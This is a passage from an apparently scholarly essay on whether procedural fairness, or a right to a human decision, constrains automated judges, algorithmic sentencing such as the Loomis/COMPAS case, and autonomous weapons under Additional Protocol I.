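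According to Nozick, an unreliable punisher who happens to pick someone guilty violates none of that person's rights, but still may not punish him, because the punisher doesn't know enough to be allowed to. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to fire at the man on the road without adequate checks even if he turned out to be a fighter, but this would not wrong *him*. The procedural objection depends on the stronger claim that it would. Nozick's demand for evidence of reliability also doesn't require a human decider, so a manufacturer with good enough test results might satisfy it.

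### Alexander's challenge

In *Are Procedural Rights Derivative Substantive Rights?* (1998), the legal theorist Larry Alexander argues that procedural rights are substantive rights against risk, rather than a separate kind of right. Substantive rights concern what others may do to us, such as locking us up or taking our property. On Alexander's view, a procedural right is a claim that the state not expose us to too great a risk of punishment we do not deserve.

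Speed limits work in a similar way. Pedestrians have a right that drivers not endanger them too much, and a limit of thirty miles an hour is one way to protect it. If better brakes made forty just as safe, pedestrians would have no claim to the lower limit. On Alexander's view, the same should hold for juries, hearings and appeals. If a cheaper procedure carried no greater risk of punishing the innocent, nobody could complain about losing the old one. On this view, a machine that convicted fewer innocent people than a jury would also protect the defendant's right better.

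The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman concludes, more starkly, that people have no basic procedural rights of the kind that most of us believe in. He holds that people who commit crimes forfeit their right not to be punished. On this view, punishing Ana without a trial might be reckless and might frighten everybody else, but it would not wrong her. The parallel with war is uncomfortable for critics of autonomous weapons, because the law already permits each side to kill the other's fighters.

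One reply is that taking a reckless chance with somebody wrongs her even if nothing bad results. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs her even if the gun only clicks. Officials who jailed Ana on a hunch would have taken a similar chance with her, since for all they knew she was innocent. So even the guilty can complain about being jailed on a hunch. But their complaint is that the officials knew too little, and a more reliable procedure would answer it with or without a hearing.

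A defender of non-instrumental value therefore has to find something that would be missing without a fair procedure even if the risk of error stayed the same. It must be something the state owes to guilty and innocent defendants alike, not just a benefit to the public. The defender also has to explain why only a fair procedure can supply it. If the missing thing is respect, for example, why couldn't the state convict Ana from a file and send her a courteous letter?

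Waldron has the best answer to that last question. The respect he describes means letting a person's own view count as a reason in the decision about her, and a letter that arrives afterwards cannot do this. Alexander might reply that Ana then simply has one more substantive right, a right against being treated as though she had no view. The defender can accept that label, because the procedural objection requires only that a court could still violate the right while reaching the correct verdict.

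The remaining dispute is about whether fair procedures have any value besides preventing mistakes. Imagine that a secret panel convicts Ana from a file, and that secret panels are exactly as accurate as public trials. Most people would probably still say that the panel wronged her. A sceptic can answer that nobody has ever encountered such a panel. Real secret courts make terrible mistakes and serve terrible governments, so our reaction may be a sound response to danger that persists even when the example rules the danger out. Experiments can help, because researchers can vary accuracy and procedure separately and see which one people respond to.

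### Do people find machine judges fair?

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with American adults. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case. In one version, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, a court denies him bail on a marijuana charge. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

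The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 new participants.

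| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated machine judges as less fair than human judges, by a similar amount in all three stories. That is surprising if human judgement matters most where blame and character are at stake, because the prison sentence depended on what John deserved, while the refund depended on a smudge.

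A hearing and an interpretable decision each closed about half of the gap between the human and the algorithm. An algorithm that offered both scored roughly as well as a human who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But that comparison favors the algorithm. When both offered a hearing, the human still scored higher, because the hearing raised the human's ratings too. In the 2021 experiment, the human led by about 0.52 points without hearings and 0.65 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people saw some point in speaking to a machine, contrary to what Fuller's account might lead us to expect, but they still preferred a human who offered the same thing.

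Chen and colleagues also tried to explain the preference. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If they are roughly right, they support the sceptic. Participants read that the algorithm was very accurate, but many apparently did not believe it, and their doubts lowered their ratings of its fairness. The estimates also leave a sizeable part of the gap unexplained.

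Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the sceptic's view more directly. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied independently in whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, in who made the decision, and in whether applicants could get an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or the assurance of an independent bias audit.

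Applicants valued an appeal about equally whether wrongful rejections were rare or common. If they wanted it only because it corrects mistakes, they should have wanted it more when there were more mistakes. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would help five in every hundred qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and fifteen at the highest. On average, offering an appeal raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and this effect varied across error rates by less than a narrow margin that the researchers had fixed in advance. The same was true of the human evaluation from the start and of the audit. Involving a human in the decision had a larger effect of about 27 points, nearly as large as that of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The researchers could not show that this effect was equally steady across error rates, but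 they found no evidence that it grew as errors became more common.

This is some of the better evidence that people value procedures for more than catching errors, but it has gaps. Respondents may not have done the multiplication. They may also have assumed that a company with a bad screening system would run a bad appeal, since the researchers told them only that a review was available. Even the best system in the study made mistakes, so respondents were never asked how much they would value an appeal if there were no errors to correct.

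Wang and colleagues also review earlier studies. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Allan Lind and others, people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if it was too late to change the decision. In a 2022 study, people wanted AI decisions to be interpretable at every level of accuracy tested, though less strongly as accuracy rose. Together with the job seekers' choices, these findings suggest that people value having a voice partly for its own sake. The small figure for voice in the robot court experiments need not contradict this. It concerns why people prefer humans to machines, and people can care about speaking while also thinking that a machine could listen.

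### How far the experiments can settle the question

These reactions matter to the moral question in two ways. First, philosophers rely on intuitions about cases like Ana's, so it is useful to know whether thousands of other people share them when the error rate varies. Second, respect depends partly on shared understandings. If everyone in a society regarded a hearing before a machine as an insult, holding one there might well be insulting, just as a gesture can be rude in one country and friendly in another.

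But people can feel fairly treated when they are not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and imagine governments staging long hearings that never affect the outcome, or giving reassuring but false explanations. In their follow-up with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues 2026), a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This closed the fairness gap even when the human barely looked at the case. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues 2026) likewise found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones. If a glance from a human satisfies most people as well as a careful review, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the defendant got the attention Waldron thinks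 she deserves.

A person must also survive a decision to get the psychological benefits of a fair procedure. A defendant who believes the court heard her is more likely to accept the verdict and obey the law afterwards, which gives governments a good reason to care about perceived fairness. The fighter on the road dies without knowing who or what chose him as a target. If he has a claim to a fair decision, that claim cannot depend on how the decision felt to him. Dworkin's moral harm is similar, since a man can suffer it without ever learning of the injustice.

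## Do people have a right to a human decision when algorithms help to sentence them?

The robot court experiments asked people about imaginary judges, but software already plays a part in real sentencing. Several American states require or allow judges to see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The best-known challenge to this practice is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have contested the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The complaint was about how the judge reached the sentence, not its length, so it resembles the procedural objection to autonomous weapons.

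### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge ordered a background report, which came with an assessment from a program called COMPAS. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment they need.

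COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares him with other people in a data set. It then rates three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. His report listed 21 questions about his record and the answers, such as that he had twelve earlier arrests. It did not show how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

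The report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge replied that the score had only confirmed his other findings, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

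### Three complaints about due process

Loomis first argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court had ruled against a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, so he could correct its 21 answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The court accepted that he could not examine the formula. The evidence about COMPAS was mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, although a later California study was more favourable. Nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Journalists at ProPublica had also found that in one Florida county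 COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white defendants, but Northpointe disputed this finding.

He also claimed a right to an individualised sentence, which he thought a score based on group data could not give him. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, where the company knows which groups of drivers crash more often but not whether a particular driver will. Wisconsin's corrections department says that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process. But it thought that weighing the score alongside everything else gives a judge more information about the defendant, and it expected judges to use their discretion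 in each case. The corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with COMPAS about one time in ten.

Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS took gender into account. The two sides could not agree on how, because the formula was secret. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. Loomis pointed out that even accurate generalisations about men and women can be unconstitutional, but the case he cited concerned equal protection, and he had not brought an equal protection claim.

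The court upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS assessment must include written warnings. Among other things, the warnings must say that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores overrate the risk from minority offenders. In a separate opinion, the chief justice wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Another justice complained that the lawyers had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked, and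 that the court had nonetheless refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

These limits mean that a human has to choose the sentence. But the court imposed them because COMPAS describes groups rather than individuals, its accuracy was uncertain, and Northpointe had built it for a different purpose. The court said that better tools might remove its concerns, and it did not hold that machines are inherently unfit to pass sentence.

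The court also relied on the judge's statement that the score had made no difference, but this is a weaker answer than it looks. A witness who confirms what a judge already believes can make the judge more certain, and the defence would still want to cross-examine that witness. The House of Lords set aside Lord Cottenham's rulings without anyone having to show that his shares had changed them. If due process has any value beyond its effect on outcomes, a defendant can have grounds for complaint even if a better procedure would have led to the same sentence.

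### What European law gives, and to whom

European law goes further on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them that are based solely on automated processing. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Article 22 applies even when the machine makes no mistake, so a bank may violate it by letting a program refuse a loan on its own, even if any sensible banker would also have refused.

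The exceptions are large, however. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Nor does it apply if somebody meaningfully reviews the machine's output, and it is unclear how much review is enough. (In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered when a credit score is already a decision.)

Loomis would have gained little from Article 22, because a human judge sentenced him and the GDPR does not cover criminal justice. The Law Enforcement Directive, the police data directive that Brehm discusses, does cover it. But under its Article 11, a state may pass a law that lets a machine decide, as long as the person can then turn to a human. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a human judge. One of its recitals says that final decisions in court must remain a human activity, but recitals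 explain a law's purpose and do not create rights.

None of these laws protects the fighter on the road. Like the directive, the GDPR does not cover national security. It also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, does not cover national defence. Convention 108+, the Council's updated data protection treaty, includes a right against automated decisions but lets states make exceptions for defence.

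Fighters may still have a moral claim to a human decision despite the exemptions. Governments normally deal with weapons in other treaties, and the people who drafted these laws were thinking about banks, employers and police forces. But critics cannot cite the European right as if it already covered targets.

### Why Huq rejects the right

In 2020 the American law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined what such a right would mean and what could justify it. People choose a program's purpose, select its data and adjust it until it works, so hardly any machine decision is free of human involvement. He therefore concludes that the right must be to human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. This clarifies the disagreement with Heller, who says that the humans who set a weapon's rules have decided to kill. The officer on the road did decide that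 morning, but a right to a human decision would require somebody to decide again once the machine had found a man who matched the description.

Huq argues against basing the right on accuracy, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people in the kinds of prediction that governments give to software. A study of domestic violence cases estimated that following a forecasting program could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. A program's errors may still fall more heavily on one race than another, but human judges can be just as unfair in this way and make more errors.

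Another argument for a right to a human decision is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, whatever the result. Huq doubts that this requires a human to decide. A criminal court may baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm would. Facing a person is not always more dignified, either, since an overworked official may judge someone in minutes, expose her failings to strangers or dislike her. He suspects that the wish for a human decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

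Huq spends longer on the wish to offer reasons. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show that everyone should be able to ask for human review, but Huq replies that reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Several studies have found that predictions of reoffending get worse when officials override the scores. After the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in 2005 by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Huq would rather correct the data for everybody than correct errors for one applicant at a time.

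The state might instead owe people a reasoned and individual decision, whatever they could add to it themselves. But officials give no reasons for many of their decisions, and a program's designers have reasons for building it as they do. A program can also use facts about one person, and human officials often generalise. Huq sees no general objection to using group data when the state is predicting something, but he takes the objection more seriously when a court is deciding what somebody has already done.

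He explains the difference with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would normally have noticed if the screen had been another colour. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's would not deter crime, since the punishment would not depend on what each of them did. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the defendant cannot complain about losing it. This is too quick, because if a court convicts a man on the grounds that most people like him are guilty, he can object that his own conduct made no difference, whether or not anyone else is deterred.

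Finally, human decisions may benefit society as a whole. Huq briefly gives the example of autonomous drones. If keeping a person involved in the decision led armed forces to strike less often, without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks one could plausibly speak of an obligation to do so. But this obligation would rest on the overall number of strikes, so it would not show that any particular target had a right to a human decision.

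Huq's replies are strong against the claim that human review reduces mistakes. They are weaker against Waldron, who thinks that a hearing lets a person's own view count in the decision about her. Taylor had something to say, and at first nobody took it into account. Telling her that reviewers would have made other mistakes in other people's cases does not answer that complaint. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on letting people take part personally in legal processes, though he does not find the claim compelling. But even if Waldron is right, Taylor has a claim only to a decider who takes account of what she says. Showing that the decider must be human would require a further argument that no machine could do this.

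### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines out of decisions that have too little data, nothing measurable to predict, or a moral element. In 2020 he could present the moral restriction as a technical limit. Language models can now generate long answers to moral questions, so anyone who wants to keep them from deciding such questions needs a moral reason as well.

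The administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese endorses this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He argues that if machines decide better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against a right to a worse decision. He also thinks many people like dealing with machines. eBay offers an automated service for disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. The eBay example is weak evidence about courts, because its customers chose the site and usually risk no more than the price of a purchase. His argument is more persuasive for someone who has waited years for a ruling on her benefits.

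On the road, a right to a well-calibrated decision would protect a villager whom a poorly tested weapon might mistake for a fighter, but not an actual fighter, whom a well-calibrated weapon would correctly identify and kill.

### The case for a human judge

In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany takes the opposite view from Huq, arguing that the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right. It has spread beyond Europe to a 2021 Chinese law, consumer laws in some American states, and an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023. To become a human right, a digital right must belong to everyone, nobody may lose it through status or conduct, and states must have a duty to protect it. Shany thinks the reasons lawmakers have given fit this pattern. Lawmakers fear that automated decisions are arbitrary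 and unaccountable, leave people unable to take part, and replace human beings with their "data shadows".

This is good evidence that many governments want some protection against automated decisions, but weaker evidence that people have a moral right to a human one. Shany (2023) calls his inquiry in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* mostly descriptive, because it explores how lawmakers have justified the right so far. The laws also define the right differently. Some ban certain decisions, while others let people opt out or appeal. Convention 108+ forbids a significant decision based solely on automated processing only if nobody has taken the person's views into consideration. That wording protects a person's chance to answer at least as much as her claim to a human decider.

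Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, adds an argument about rank. Someone with power over another person's fate ranks above that person, so letting machines make such decisions might suggest that machines rank above human beings. A right to opt out would reaffirm people's standing. Shany presents this as a view some people hold, and he grants that others may prefer a machine. The argument seems to depend on who people think is exercising the power. A driver fined by a speed camera does not usually feel that the camera outranks him, because he blames the authority that installed it. He might feel differently about a machine that weighed his character and chose his prison sentence.

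A better reason for insisting on a human judge is that she could stand in the defendant's place. A judge or juror lives under the law she applies and could one day be tried herself. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who developed this argument in 2019, think that in a democracy people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. A machine cannot go to prison, so it fails this test however accurate it is. The argument also gives Ana, the guilty cashier, grounds to complain if a machine convicts her, since she can demand to be judged by an equal even though the verdict would be the same.

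Unlike Waldron's account, this one explains why the decider must be human and not just a good listener, but it faces two difficulties. First, a wealthy judge may run almost no risk of ever standing trial for taking money from a till, so her equality with Ana may be mostly formal. Second, the members of a parliament that introduced a sentencing program would live under it too. If they are the ones who really judge Ana, through rules they could one day face themselves, the roles are already reversible. A defender could answer that a parliament judges only types of case, and that Ana is entitled to an equal who judges her own case. This answer requires the decision to be both human and individualised, which is more demanding than requiring either alone.

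### Testing the objections on a robot judge

COMPAS only advised a judge, but in *Iudicium ex Machinae* the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2020) considers a program whose output would ordinarily be the sentence. He would have programmers write out a theory of just sentencing for the machine to apply. He would not train it on past cases, because he believes that courts have punished too harshly and that a program would learn to do the same. Thomsen argues that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than judges do, since people are bad at weighing many factors at once. He concludes that courts ought to use it if all else is equal, and most of his chapter examines whether that condition holds.

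Many people object that every case is unique. Thomsen replies that a case has endless features but only a few matter, and we can use a theory of just sentencing to identify them. If nobody can list every mitigating circumstance in advance, a judge can still tell the program whether there is one. Loomis's complaint about secrecy would disappear if the government published the program, and Thomsen treats publication as essential. Judges, by contrast, often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons. A program that was not trained on old cases would not copy the bias in them. If the theory itself led to inequality, a human judge who applied it would produce the same inequality. On privacy, Thomsen replies that the program would need no more information about an offender than a judge does.

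Thomsen also considers the objection that nobody knows which theory of punishment is right. He suggests that a program could combine several theories, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. Suppose one theory has a 45% chance of being right and recommends 30 days in prison, another has a 30% chance and recommends 180 days, and a third has a 25% chance and recommends 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days. He notes that a serious version would be more complicated, because many theories treat too much punishment as worse than too little. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it has a drawback for the offender. None of the three theories recommends 101 days, so if she asked why she deserved that sentence, the honest answer would be that it was an average of different theories' recommendations. Human judges may compromise in a similar way, though less openly.

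Thomsen's own greatest worry is political. In some countries, politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges use their discretion to soften the effect. A program written in such a country would probably be severe, and no judge would moderate its sentences. He therefore thinks automated sentencing is permissible in principle, but that perhaps we ought not to try it.

His replies deal well with secrecy and with the claim that no rule could capture a unique case. They do not address the argument from role reversal, which would apply to his machine even if it always found the just sentence. A right to a human judge would mean that all else is not equal. His machine also still depends on people, because somebody has to recognise that a defendant acted under pressure or in desperation before the program can give that fact any weight. Asaro thought machines could not do this sort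 of interpretation.

### What critics of autonomous weapons can borrow

The right to a human judge is disputed even in criminal courts, where the defendant can speak, there is time to listen, and the state claims authority over her. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore cannot assume the right exists and extend it to war, though some of the arguments for it may support their case.

Article 22 shows that the law can treat an automated decision as objectionable without first finding a mistake in it, as the procedural objection requires. But the European right is much weaker than what critics of autonomous weapons want. Asaro wants a ban that would hold however well the machines performed, and Heyns compares machine killing to torture. Article 22 allows exceptions for consent, contracts and ordinary legislation, whereas no treaty permits torture on those grounds, even if the person can ask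 for human review.

European law also often permits an automated decision if a person can correct it afterwards. A court can release a prisoner whom a program wrongly kept in jail, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. This is partly why a human would have to decide before the attack, if the fighter had a right to a human decision at all.

Critics could also use Huq's distinction between predicting and establishing facts. COMPAS predicted what Loomis might do, whereas a targeting system has to establish whether the man on the road is a fighter now. A weapon that fired at everyone on the road because nine in ten people there were fighters would rely on evidence like the laptop owner's. But a weapon that had its camera on this man, and would hold fire if he looked different, would have evidence more like the friend's. The distinction therefore rules out some crude weapons but doesn't show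 that a human must decide.

Role reversal is the most promising argument to borrow, because it would exclude even a perfect machine. In war, though, the soldier watching the road and the fighter are connected by the fact that each may lawfully kill the other, not by shared citizenship and a common criminal law. A machine has no life to lose, but the pilot of a remote drone may be thousands of miles from any danger, and many critics accept such drones. If it is enough that the enemy could lawfully attack the pilot, then it is enough that the enemy could lawfully attack the officer who activated the machine that morning. Critics who condemn the machine but not the drone would have to explain why the person who is open to attack, as the target is, must also be the one who selects the target.

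## What procedural duties does the law attach to killing in war?

Laws on automated decisions mostly exempt the armed forces, but the law of war has its own procedural rules. The most detailed are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept many of its rules on attack as customary law, which binds every state.

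### What attackers must do before they fire

Suppose the soldier watching the road sees a man with something long over his shoulder. Under Article 57, the soldier must do everything feasible to verify that the man is a lawful target. If doubt remains about whether he is a civilian, Article 50 requires the soldier to treat him as one. The soldier must also obey the proportionality rule and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the soldier must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the man is a farmer with a hoe, the soldier must call off the attack.

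The precautions an attacker must take depend on what is "feasible". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that an army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must use the most effective means reasonably available to it and look for more information when in doubt. If time passes between the decision and the attack, the attackers must also update what they know. This is hard for an officer who activates a machine in the morning, because conditions on the road may change by noon. Either the machine or someone else must therefore keep checking until the attack.

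The duty to verify requires attackers to make a proper effort to check their target, so those who do so and still kill a civilian have not broken it. Conversely, Quéguiner argues that bombing on mere suspicion in itself violates the principle of distinction. He criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, in which the attackers reportedly traced satellite phones without knowing for certain who was carrying them. By his reasoning, the strikes would have been unlawful even if the intended targets had been carrying all the phones.

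The law of war therefore already accepts part of the procedural objection, since a killing can be unlawful because of how the attackers decided on it. But such a killing does not necessarily wrong the person killed. Article 57 begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and most of its rules plainly exist for civilians' benefit. It also requires attackers to verify that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits the attack, and Article 41 protects fighters who have surrendered or are out of action. The fighter on the road therefore has an interest in the check too, but only in the attackers not mistaking his condition. If he is armed and fit, a careful check does not help him.

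### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions by what the attacker knew at the time, not by how things turned out. The rule goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 to slow a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him. Nobuo Hayashi, in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), describes research that casts doubt on the acquittal. It suggests that Rendulic did not think destruction on that scale was militarily necessary, and that the plan came from Nazi officials who wanted to empty the region before Norway's government returned from exile. The rule against hindsight survived, on the condition that a mistake is reasonable as well as honest.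 A commander who fails to check the available information has not acted reasonably.

*Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo, applies a similar standard. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected. They also held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant. His clothing, activity, age and sex may all count as evidence. To convict the attacker, however, prosecutors must show that no reasonable person could have believed it. Doubt therefore favours the target on the road and the attacker in the dock. (Not every army agreed about the target. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war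 denied until 2023 that custom contained any presumption of civilian status.)

If courts must judge a careful commander without hindsight, they should judge a careless one the same way. Someone who fires without checking the target has failed to verify it, even if the person killed turns out to be a fighter. He would probably escape punishment, though, because the crime of attacking civilians, as the Galić judges defined it, requires civilian victims.

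This standard is hard to apply to a machine because it assumes a person whose position the court can imagine itself in. The officer on the road never saw the man who died. The machine detected him, but a court could not sensibly ask whether the machine's belief about him was honest. The court could instead ask whether a reasonable officer would have activated this machine on this road, given its test results and the likely traffic. That question is workable, but it concerns a type of weapon and a stretch of road rather than anyone's belief about this particular man.

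### Process without a hearing

These duties resemble parts of a trial. Attackers must have evidence, give the target the benefit of the doubt, and reconsider if new facts appear. But the target gets no notice or hearing, and the person deciding whether to attack him is his enemy. Article 57 requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, but fighters have no right to a warning and armies may ambush them.

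The Protocol gives a fighter a chance to respond in a few situations. A pilot who parachutes from a damaged aircraft and lands in enemy territory must have an opportunity to surrender before anyone attacks him, unless he is plainly engaged in a hostile act. Attackers need not offer airborne troops or other fighters that opportunity, but they must stop attacking anyone who clearly surrenders.

Much more process is available after capture. If there is doubt about whether a captured person is entitled to be a prisoner of war, Article 45 of Additional Protocol I protects him as one until a competent tribunal has decided. His captors may therefore need a tribunal's decision before they can stop treating him as a prisoner of war, while a single soldier may decide his status before killing him. Killing is graver than imprisonment, but it gets less process because before capture there is no time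 for a tribunal and the man can still shoot. Those reasons no longer apply once he is harmless and in custody.

This suggests that practical obstacles explain the missing hearing at least in part, which gives critics of autonomous weapons an argument. A soldier may die waiting to see whether the man will surrender, but if a machine waits, only the machine is at risk. If a drone could hover out of range and tell the man to drop his rifle, without endangering anybody, it would be harder to argue that combat gives him no chance to respond. The law does not require this, and waiting might let the man reach the checkpoint and kill people there. The argument also supports warning him, which a machine could do, rather than having a human make the decision.

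### Does Article 57 require a human?

None of these rules says in so many words that a human must apply it. They do differ in whom they address.

| Duty | Whom the text addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify that the target is lawful | "those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Choose means and methods that limit civilian harm | The same people |
| Refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm | The same people |
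| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Nobody in particular |
| Warn civilians | Nobody in particular |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | Nobody in particular |

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) goes through Article 57 phrase by phrase and concludes that it requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out. If a machine could do the analysis better than a soldier, he thinks the improvement should be welcome under the law. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of complying with the law but should not be an end in itself.

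The Red Cross takes the opposite view of the same rules. In a passage that Jensen quotes, it says that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make judgements that depend on the context, and that any AI system they use must enable them to do so. Greece and Germany have also interpreted the law as requiring some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Jensen denies that this requirement already exists, partly because governments disagree widely about it.

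On both readings, "those who plan or decide" are people. Jensen relies on this when he answers the worry about accountability by saying that commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle remain bound by Article 57. The readings differ on whether a commander can fulfil the duty to verify by choosing a machine that verifies well.

Jensen supports his view with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot in bad weather bombs a position without seeing it, relying on the staff who chose the target, the lawyer who reviewed it and the aircraft's computer. This is ordinary practice, so it is implausible that the person who releases a weapon must personally check everything. But people had examined that particular target before the pilot took off, whereas nobody has examined the particular target in the case of the machine on the road. The example supports spreading human judgement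 among many people, but it doesn't show that an attack can lawfully go ahead with no human judgement about the particular target.

It can also be difficult to decide when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, which affects how long precautions must continue. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. The duty falls on those with the authority and practical ability to act. If the attack begins when the officer activates the machine, checks made beforehand may be enough, as they are for a gunner who cannot recall a shell. If it begins when the missile leaves the launcher, somebody or something must keep checking until then. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack in response to what its own sensors detect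 or what others tell it. He would let the machine do this by itself, whereas the Red Cross seems to read the law as requiring that a person be able to step in.

Jensen has the better case on the wording alone, because a duty to verify does not normally forbid using a reliable instrument. But the drafters were not thinking about such machines, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have allowed one. Scholars who want the law to require a human tend to look beyond Article 57. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find some support for this requirement in the general principles of the law of war and more in human rights law. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti derive it from principles of administrative law.

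### When a government kills a named person

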